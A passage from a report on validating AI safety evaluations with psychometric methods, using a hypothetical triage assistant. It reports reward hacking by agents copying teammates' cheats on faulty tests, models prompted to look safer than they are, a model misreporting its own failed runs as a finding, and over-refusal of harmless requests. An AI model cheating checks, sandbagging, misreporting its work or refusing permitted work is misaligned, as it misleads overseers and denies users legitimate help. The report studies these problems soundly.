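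Small categories can also raise false alarms. If the company divided its 500 cases into 20 categories of 25, and the true failure rate was 2% in each, there would be an 84% chance that at least one category showed a failure rate of 8% or more. The company should therefore choose the categories and their limits before the test, and run more cases in any category that looks bad.

Some composite scores reward a system that does nothing useful. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of the model's "unsafe" answers that are correct with the share of unsafe records it identifies. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models they tested scored less than that, although all five could tell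 safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly judged 97% of the harmless records safe but scored only 0.70. Reporting the results for harmless and unsafe records separately would reveal the always-"unsafe" strategy, because it gets every harmless record wrong.

### Factor analysis and item response theory

Factor analysis uses the correlations between items, or between whole tests, across many test takers to work out how few underlying factors could produce them. If assistants that do well on questions about head injuries also do well on questions about infections, one factor may be enough. If scores on the two topics vary independently, the analyst needs at least two factors, and a single total mixes them.

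Item response theory describes how each item behaves. In a common version, the probability that a test taker passes an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test taker's level on whatever the test measures, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. An assistant at level 1 passes an item with a difficulty of 1 half the time. An assistant at level 2 passes the same item 88% of the time if its discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if its discrimination is 0.5.

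In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this formula to estimate models' levels on eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the results for 134 models. A single safety factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which the team named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

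Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, while only one is devoted to unnecessary refusals, so a model could raise its average by refusing more of everything. A regulator who set a minimum for that average would encourage developers to make their models do this.

Scoring methods may explain part of this structure. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as the judge. The two in the contextual harm factor are the only benchmarks that score answers by searching for set phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise a pattern in the data and are not necessarily validated constructs.

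These methods can also conflict with the need to cover a hazard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three tests of 25 items each could estimate the three levels with less error than random selections of the same size. That saves a lot of money when a developer wants to check every new version. But the method favours items on which models perform differently, so it can leave out an emergency that every current model recognises. The triage company should keep that emergency in its test if patients turn up with it.

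### A few dozen related models

In human testing, researchers usually fit these statistical models to data from thousands of largely independent people. AI researchers have far fewer systems to test, and many of them are related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had an unusually large sample of 192 AI systems, but 36 came from one developer, Alibaba, and many of those were different sizes or versions of the same design.

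The estimates can be unstable as a result. The team split its models into two halves and picked the 25 items that discriminated best in one half. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

In a sample of seven models, Wang and colleagues found that those better at clearing harmless records on R-Judge appeared to be worse at declining harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation disappeared when they expanded the sample to 18 models (+0.02). About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with 18 models, leaving out a single developer could move the correlation as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

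The factors that a test measures in people may not exist in models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that ran factor analyses on models' answers to personality tests and found arbitrary factors that did not match the human ones. An "extraversion" score for an LLM may therefore add up answers that have nothing in common. Jung and colleagues tested 17 models but did not attempt a factor analysis because they lacked a proper sample. Other researchers have created a sample by giving one model many invented personas, though the results may then depend on the personas.

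Studies also disagree about how many factors underlie models' abilities and conduct. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites one analysis of 29 models that found three factors of ability and another of 591 models that found a general factor explaining 66% of the variance. Its own tests of conduct, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, also pointed to one general factor, which seems to contradict the three that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. The tests and models were different, so both results could be right. A provider that wants to report a single "alignment score" can't rely on either result and needs evidence from its own test.

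### Agreement with other tests

Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence shows that it agrees less with measures of different things. Versions of the triage assistant that do well on the 500 cases should also do well on emergency cases that other doctors have written and scored, but their results should be much less closely related to how well they write poetry. Under Standard 1.16, the company must justify its choice of comparison measures, report their quality where it can, and point out anything that could make the scores agree artificially, such as a shared AI judge.

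Two methods of measuring the same trait can give opposite results. In *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the model Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire but 5 out of 5 when it described what it would do in a realistic situation. The second score is weak evidence because it came from one situation and two AI raters, but the two scores can't both describe a general trait.

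Desai and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems and checked whether the remaining benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks mostly did. Among safety benchmarks labelled "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection", many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A provider could therefore choose the bias benchmark on which its model looks best. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several different things.

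The format of a test often mattered more than its subject. Benchmarks with the same scoring format resembled one another more than benchmarks for the same concept did (regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14, respectively). In bias tests, a benchmark's results for race were closer to its own results for gender than to another benchmark's results for race.

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may measure reasoning ability rather than bias. In one question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

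### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. They put scores from a dozen capability benchmarks on a common scale and found the weighted combination that varied most between models (the first principal component). This component captured about 71% of the variance among 26 chat models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

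| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
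| Three jailbreak tests | It resists tricks to obtain harmful answers | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

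The models in that study are now several generations old, but later work broadly supports its findings. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to do worse on those benchmarks.

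Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when they gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the harmless ones. A developer could therefore make the test look independent of capability by choosing a different metric.

A low correlation with capability is also weak evidence that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores would have one too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from Ren and colleagues to compare benchmarks that had weak or negative correlations with capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of these benchmarks barely correlated with one another.

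Whether a high correlation is a fault depends on the claim. An assistant can't recognise sepsis without medical knowledge, so it would be worrying if better-informed models did no better on the triage test. A hospital that wants fewer than 2% of urgent patients to receive bad advice doesn't need to know whether the low rate comes from knowledge or from safety training. In the WMDP benchmark the link is deliberate, because the score falls as the model correctly answers more questions about dangerous subjects.

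The correlation is a problem when the claim is about something separate from ability, such as honesty. It is also a problem if the triage company moves to a larger underlying model and advertises the lower failure rate as the result of its safety work. The company could check whether the safety work lowered the rate by testing the same underlying model before and after that work.

Another option is to compare models of similar capability, which Wang and colleagues did statistically by adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests. After this adjustment, safety on AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with safety on a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, though the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the result is convergent evidence for that behaviour only.

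### Comparing languages

If the triage company offers its assistant in Polish, the same failure rate may not mean the same thing in both languages. In the fairness chapter of the Standards, Standard 3.12 makes whoever translates or adapts a test responsible for describing how they did it and providing evidence that the scores still support the intended interpretation. Standard 3.6 requires further investigation when there is credible evidence that scores differ in meaning between groups.

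Testers look for differential item functioning, where groups with the same overall level get systematically different results on a particular item. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of cases in both English and Polish, but fails one case about a stiff neck in 20% of Polish runs and almost no English runs. The translator may have chosen a word that suggests a sore muscle. Dialect can have the same effect. An Irish patient who "took a weakness" has fainted, but an assistant might think the patient feels tired.

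Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether translation changed the difficulty of individual items in tests of mathematics and general knowledge, using about 100 models and up to 11 languages. For each language, they used the quarter of the items with the most stable difficulty ranking as anchors to put the English and translated versions on the same scale, which allowed for a language being harder overall. They then compared the difficulty of each remaining item with that of its English original. The changes were concentrated in particular items rather than spread evenly across each language.

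The order of item difficulty carried over only partly between languages. On the mathematics test, agreement across all the languages was 0.54 for difficulty order and 0.19 for which items discriminated best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Results were similar in German and Russian but had little in common in French and Telugu. Mathematics problems should be among the easiest items to translate, so agreement may well be lower for requests that depend on law or manners.

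*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category.

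The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. Error rates as high as those in Japanese and Telugu could create or hide a gap as large as the real differences between languages, so the institutes based the reported rates on human labels. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*, automated results in the International Network's multilingual testing looked fairly similar across languages, with some outliers, and human language experts helped find errors in them.

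Some test items changed meaning between languages. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016. Refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt "no", so a scoring program that searched for direct refusals would miss many of them. The Cantonese test also left out jailbreaks, the category with the weakest results overall, which would inflate a total score for Cantonese.

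In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the institutes ran most tests only once, and few people reviewed each language, so a strict reviewer could make a model look unsafe in that language. The figures are also a poor guide to current models because the paper dates from February 2025.

### When one case behaves differently

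Developers of human tests consider removing items that unfairly disadvantage one group. In a safety test, removing such items could hide a real hazard. If the Polish case about a stiff neck was badly translated, the company should correct it. If the translation is natural and the assistant still misses the emergency, the failures are real and must count. Failures on the case of the patient who "took a weakness" must also count, because people in Ireland do write that way. Doctors who speak both languages can judge whether a translation is natural, and the company should ask them before they see the assistant's results.

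Overall failure rates can also mislead in comparisons between model families. Suppose two assistants built on different models each fail 1% of cases, but one fails most of the overdose cases because its developer trained it to reply to any mention of an overdose with a helpline number. Which assistant looks safer then depends on how many overdose cases the test contains. A hospital choosing between them needs each assistant's failure rate for each condition.

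Item response theory can also flag a model whose pattern of answers is unlikely for its overall level, for example because it fails easy items and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be especially cautious on part of a test, to imitate a model making itself look safer than it is. Their check caught at least 80% of these runs while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. It caught only about 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% in both situations. Models following an instruction may be easier to catch than models trained to hide what they are doing.

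A related check would help the triage company notice if the supplier changed a rented model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers to 500 items from each of 16 rented services, compared them with stored answers, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. The company could store the answers from its compliance test and repeat some of the cases every month. If the new answers differ from the stored ones by more than repeated runs of the same model normally do, the company should find out whether the supplier has changed the model before relying on the old failure rate.

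## Showing that the score predicts behaviour in use

So far the triage company has compared its test only with other tests, but its claim is about the advice that real patients will get on hospital websites in the year after release. To support that claim directly, the company needs a criterion (an outcome measured separately from the test) and evidence that test scores predict it. Under Standard 1.17, anyone who relies on a criterion must report how suitable it is and how well they measured it. Under Standard 1.18, anyone who asserts that a certain score predicts adequate performance must report the level of performance that goes with each level of score.

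### Measuring the criterion

The natural criterion for triage is the share of urgent patients in real use whom the assistant tells to wait. Somebody has to establish, without relying on the assistant or the test, which patients were urgent. Doctors could phone a sample of patients within a few hours, or check hospital records a week later. They shouldn't see the assistant's advice first, because it might sway them. The company also shouldn't score the real conversations with the AI judge from the test, because if the judge made the same errors in both, the test would look more predictive than it is.

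Suppose version 5, which failed 0.8% of the test cases, goes into a pilot in which a nurse checks every reply before the patient sees it. Of 10,000 users, the assistant advises 4,000 to wait and 6,000 to get care. Doctors follow up a random 1,000 of the first group and find 10 urgent patients. They follow up a random 600 of the second group and find 200. Scaled up, that makes 40 missed emergencies and 2,000 recognised ones:

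40 / (40 + 2,000) ≈ 2.0%

The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 3.5%, even if the company ignores the uncertainty in the 2,000. So after 1,600 follow-ups the company still can't tell whether the rate in real use is below 2%. The follow-ups also have errors, since the people who don't answer the phone may include the sickest.

### Expected outcomes at each score

A correlation between test scores and the criterion can't replace the information that Standard 1.18 requires. If every version of the assistant failed three times as often with patients as on the test, the correlation would be perfect, but a version with a 1.8% failure rate on the test would give bad advice to 5.4% of urgent patients. Keeping the failure rate in use to 2% would require a limit of about 0.7% on the test.

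A table of expected outcomes avoids this problem. Here is an invented one for 12 versions, including some that the company weakened on purpose:

| Failure rate on the test | Versions | Average failure rate in use | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 4 | 1.7% | 0.9% to 2.6% |
| 1% to 2% | 5 | 3.4% | 1.8% to 5.5% |
| 2% to 4% | 3 | 6.1% | 4.0% to 8.3% |

A hospital can see from this that a version with a 1.8% failure rate on the test will probably exceed 2% in use. The company should make a separate table for children, because the failure rate in use may be much higher for them at the same test score.

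The study includes weakened versions because a company would normally pilot only versions that passed. Those versions have a narrow range of scores, so even a good test seems to predict little. Statisticians can correct a correlation for this, but under the Standards they should report the uncorrected figure as well. The company can safely collect data on weak versions in a silent trial. The software sends each real message to the assistant and stores the reply, while the patient sees only a nurse's advice.

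If the company runs the silent trial in the same month as the test, the study is concurrent. In a predictive study, the criterion data come later, for example from the year after release. A concurrent study is quicker and can inform the decision to release. But the written claim covers a whole year, including a flu season and regular users who learn to write shorter messages, and only a predictive study can check that. The company needs both, because it may have replaced the tested version by the time the predictive results arrive.

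### Possible criteria and their biases

| Criterion | What it adds to the test | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Real messages, which give the model little reason to suspect a test | Patients never react to the assistant, so its questions go unanswered |
| Staged trial with users | Whole exchanges, and what people decide afterwards | Volunteers who act out symptoms are neither ill nor frightened |
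| Sample of real conversations | Ordinary use without supervision | The conversation rarely reveals what happened to the patient |
| Incident reports | Serious harm, often with a medical investigation | Most failures go unreported, and publicity brings in more reports |
| Expert red-teaming | Rare failures that ordinary users seldom trigger | Experts look for the worst cases, so their success rate doesn't estimate the failure rate |

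Incident reports are probably the most tempting of these, because they cost little and usually make the product look better than it is. If hospitals reported one in five of the 40 missed emergencies, the company would hear of eight and might put its failure rate at 0.4% instead of 2%. Reports are more useful for finding kinds of failure that the test left out.

### People using medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial comparing models alone with people using them. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out. Each participant chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had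 listed the relevant conditions.

One group of participants used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, one used Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home. The team collected 600 responses from each group, then gave the same scenarios directly to the models. It also repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient.

| Who answered | Right course of action | At least one relevant condition |
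|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| LLM playing a patient, with a model's help | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People with a model's help | Below 44.2% | Below 34.5% |

When real people used the models, scores fell by at least 12 percentage points on the course of action and 60 on the conditions, though Llama 3's drop on the course of action was not statistically significant. People who used their normal sources did about as well on the course of action as those who used a model, and better on the conditions.

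Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when they saw the full scenario, and many participants then left that condition out of their answers. The team read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

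The triage company's doctors wrote complete messages, so its 500 cases could miss bad advice caused by incomplete ones, which is one of the most common problems. The company's written claim doesn't cover the other problem, that people don't take in good advice, but a hospital would want to know about it.

Neither medical exam questions nor LLM patients predicted these results well. The team scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The LLM patients were hardly better predictors. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people varied. When the LLM patients did 10 points better on a scenario, people did only 2 to 3 points better, and there was no relationship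 for identifying conditions.

The sizes of these drops may not apply to current products. The trial took place in late 2024 with models that are now old, and the participants weren't ill. It also used doctors' opinion of the right decision as its criterion, rather than patient outcomes. Newer models may ask better questions, but that wouldn't help in a product where the assistant can't ask any.

### Questionnaires and conduct

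Jung and colleagues, whose sexism and racism questionnaires agreed with each other as theory predicts, also gave the models practical tasks. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women and counted the stereotyped words. For racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to large US cities and compared how prosperous those areas were. For morality, they had the models give advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

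The questionnaires were moderately reliable. Rewording the questions changed most models' answers about as much as it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. None of the questionnaires predicted conduct well. Across 16 models, the correlations were weakly positive or negative. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women or Black people triggers trained safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not.

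The sexism criterion has a flaw of the kind that Standard 1.17 is meant to expose. Its list of "communal" words, which stereotypes associate with women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". If a model wrote the same letter for both candidates, "her work" would count as communal and "his work" would not, so some of the measured sexism comes from English grammar. The housing task also gave a negative correlation and doesn't have this flaw, which makes the racism result more convincing. But with only sixteen models, a correlation of −0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.3. The study gives good reason to reject a questionnaire score as evidence of fair conduct, but weaker reason to believe that the relationship is really reversed.

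### Benchmarks and office work

General capability scores have a similar weakness. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into an index and also tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the work tasks.

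Their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had also been close on the index, at 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Both scored 65% on the real tasks in the October round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Models with nearly equal index scores therefore performed equally well on real tasks in one round and very differently in the next. All the tasks come from one employer, so the gap might be smaller or larger elsewhere.

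The scores also need a standard for what counts as adequate. When a model's work meets 65% of an employee's requirements, Hong and colleagues count it as a failure because a manager would reject or revise work of that quality. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who didn't check the work could have published a false result, no matter how many other requirements the work met.

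### Agents that work with other agents

Many products now combine several AI agents, but most tests examine one at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty check that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade them to write code just to get past the check. Of the agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna that worked alone, 7% did so anyway. When agents could see a teammate's cheat in a shared record that labelled it as accepted, 94% cheated. An AI reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat helped only partly, because 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat.

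The effect differed between models:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |

GPT-4.1 looks safer than GPT-5.6 Terra in the first column and much less safe in the second, so a test without the shared record would mislead a buyer choosing between them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The differences between models are too large for a standard correction to single-agent results to work.

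Luna's 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of one sentence in the instructions. In a separate experiment, single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, agents in teams with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. The wording of the instructions can therefore explain part of the apparent difference between working alone and working in a team.

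Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved a faulty check, so 94% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents cheat. The triage assistant works alone, so it doesn't need such a test for now. It would need one if a hospital let it read how other agents had handled earlier patients, because a record of emergencies marked "advised to wait, case closed" might influence its advice.

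### Harms too rare or too grave to observe

A pilot can measure how often the assistant gives bad advice, but not how often that advice kills patients. To show with 95% confidence that the advice kills fewer than one urgent patient in 100,000, the company would have to follow about 300,000 of them without one such death. Testers also cannot wait to see whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. In such cases, they need a substitute for the criterion.

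They can count a more common event that can lead to the harm, as the triage company does when it counts missed emergencies instead of deaths. This works only if that event and the harm are linked as expected. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, researchers gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. But more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

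Testers can also substitute a safe task for the dangerous one. In a human uplift study, for example, novices might carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills, with or without the model's help. Biologists then have to judge how similar the skills are.

Expert red-teaming is a third option. If experts get the model to produce a dangerous answer, they have proved that it can. If they fail, how much that shows depends on their effort and skill, which a developer can check by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the model. A team that finds only four of ten planted weaknesses has probably missed real ones too.

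A provider that uses any of these stand-ins should name it in its claim. Evidence can support the claim that "the model gave novices no measurable help with this procedure". Concluding from this that "the model will not help anyone make a weapon" takes expert judgement, and a regulator should ask for safeguards that still work if that judgement is wrong.

### Reusing evidence from another system or setting

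Criterion studies are expensive, so providers will want to use results from studies done elsewhere. Employment psychologists also had to decide whether results carry over from one setting to another. For a long time they thought every employer needed a local study, because a test's correlation with job performance varied a great deal between workplaces. Later analyses that pooled many studies found that, in some fields, much of this variation came from small samples, narrow ranges of scores and unreliable performance ratings. Where that is so, an employer can rely on the pooled result, a practice called validity generalisation.

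Chance can mislead the triage company in the same way. If three hospitals each follow 200 urgent patients and the true failure rate is 2% everywhere, one hospital could easily see one failure (0.5%) and another eight (4%). This difference wouldn't show that the assistant works better in the first hospital, and pooling the data from all three would give a better estimate for each.

The Standards allow this kind of reuse when there are many earlier studies, they resemble the new situation, and their results form a consistent pattern. Studies can differ in how they measured the test score and the criterion, and in the type of job, the people tested and the period. An AI provider can compare studies in much the same way, with the product in place of the job and the model version in place of the people tested. It must also compare the users, who have no counterpart in a written exam.

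The evidence on LLMs does not yet justify borrowing much validity evidence from other models. In Vaid's experiments, models that faced the same accepted cheat ranged from never cheating to nearly always cheating, a far wider range than chance would produce. A good pilot of a competitor's triage product is therefore weak evidence about this one, even if both passed the same test. Findings about people rather than a particular model, such as patients' tendency to leave out symptoms, should apply better to other products.

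The triage company has the strongest case for reusing its pilot results if a fourth Irish hospital wants the same version on a similar website for similar patients. The company could rely on the pooled pilots and follow up a small sample to check for surprises. If that hospital wanted patients to dictate their messages by phone, the wording would change and transcription would introduce errors, so the company should run a silent trial first. A hospital that wanted the assistant in Polish would need its own pilot.

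## Examining the consequences of using the test

In the triage company's pilot, version 5 told 6,000 of the 10,000 users to get care, and the doctors' follow-up suggests that about 4,000 of them could safely have waited. That is about half of the roughly 7,960 users who had no urgent complaint. This problem can't show up in the company's 500 cases, because all of them are urgent. Testing specialists agree that somebody should examine such effects, but they disagree about whether the effects are relevant to validity.

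### The dispute over consequences

Messick counted social consequences as validity evidence, so on that view a crowded emergency department bears on the validity of the triage score.

Critics think that treating consequences as part of validity combines two separate questions. James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, argued in 1997 that testers should study social consequences but shouldn't call them validity. Borsboom's causal view also excludes them from validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek (2015) separates what a score means from whether anyone should use it for a given purpose, and argues that evidence on one can't make up for missing evidence on the other. For example, a biology exam's match to the syllabus doesn't show that schools should refuse diplomas to pupils who fail it, nor would persuading more pupils to stay in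 school show that the exam measures biology.

Cizek accepts that a test's consequences occasionally reveal something about what its scores mean. In one experiment, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. When the line was very close to them, the men did worse because their longer arms left them cramped. Their higher failure rate showed that the test of "packing speed" was partly a test of arm length.

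The Standards say that when a test has unintended consequences, someone should investigate whether construct-irrelevant variance or construct underrepresentation caused them (Standard 1.25). If so, the consequences count against validity. If not, they may still be a good reason not to use the test. For example, a personality test may predict job performance well but make applicants feel that the employer is prying. The employer could drop the test for that reason even though the scores can be interpreted as intended.

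| View | What an assessor would do about the unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|
| Messick | Weigh them with all the other evidence in a single judgement of validity |
| Popham, Borsboom and Cizek | Decide what the score means, then judge separately whether hospitals should rely on it |
| The Standards | Trace the referrals to their cause, and count them against validity only if the cause is a fault in the test |

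For the separate judgement about use, Cizek recommends the methods of programme evaluation, such as cost-benefit analysis and identifying everyone the decision affects.

Under the Standards' rule, whether the test needs to include minor complaints depends on the company's written claim. The first part of the claim concerns the failure rate among urgent complaints, so the test does not need minor ones. But the company also claims that hospitals can use the assistant without a nurse. This requires the assistant to recognise minor complaints too, so the test omits cases that are essential to this part of the claim.

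The Standards' rule seems the most practical of the three for compliance because it shows what needs to be fixed. If the test caused the problem, the company should write new cases. Otherwise, a better test won't help, and the hospitals may need to change how they use the assistant.

### Refusing too much

Tests of general chatbots have a similar problem. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) placed refusals in the least harmful category of its scale, so the Claude models' low harm scores partly reflected how often they refused.

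Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to watch for. An early set, XSTest, had 250 handwritten requests, and by 2024 some leading models answered nearly all of them. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated its requests automatically. A language model with few restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five similar-sounding harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 requests, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones. *OR-Bench* also includes 600 harmful requests to identify models that accept everything.

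Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relationship between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (−0.03 across 21 open models). Five of their results on OR-Bench show how widely models differ:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
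|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

The two studies measured safety differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, so a model that is quick to refuse scores high on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a response as unsafe only if its content was harmful, so a model could also score as safe by answering carefully. With 21 models, the 95% interval of about −0.46 to 0.41 allows for a moderate correlation but not one near 0.89. Qwen's results show that a model can do well on both measures, so an assessor has good reason to ask for both.

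Recent results depend heavily on which product the tester used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The public gets Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with extra safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that these block some harmless uses, so the Mythos result doesn't describe what most users experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when the testing company Vals AI tried it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later retrained its biology filter on more detailed rules about harmless uses. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%.

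Over-refusal is also common in models that take spoken requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of harmless ones that sounded harmful.

Once models refuse nearly all harmful requests, an assessor learns more from how they handle harmless ones. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of harmful requests acceptably but refused 0.23% of harmless ones, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor in tests, but also over-refused more. But a model can do well on both measures. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

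A scoring fault can encourage over-refusal too. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* safety report, a low score in the "hate" category turned out to come from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow. Training the model to raise that score might have made it worse at translation without making it safer.

Over-refusal counts against the test's validity if the provider claims that its model has good judgement or is fit for general use. If the claim covers only harmful answers, over-refusal is a drawback of the policy, and people deciding whether to use the product still need to know about it.

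### Optimising to the test

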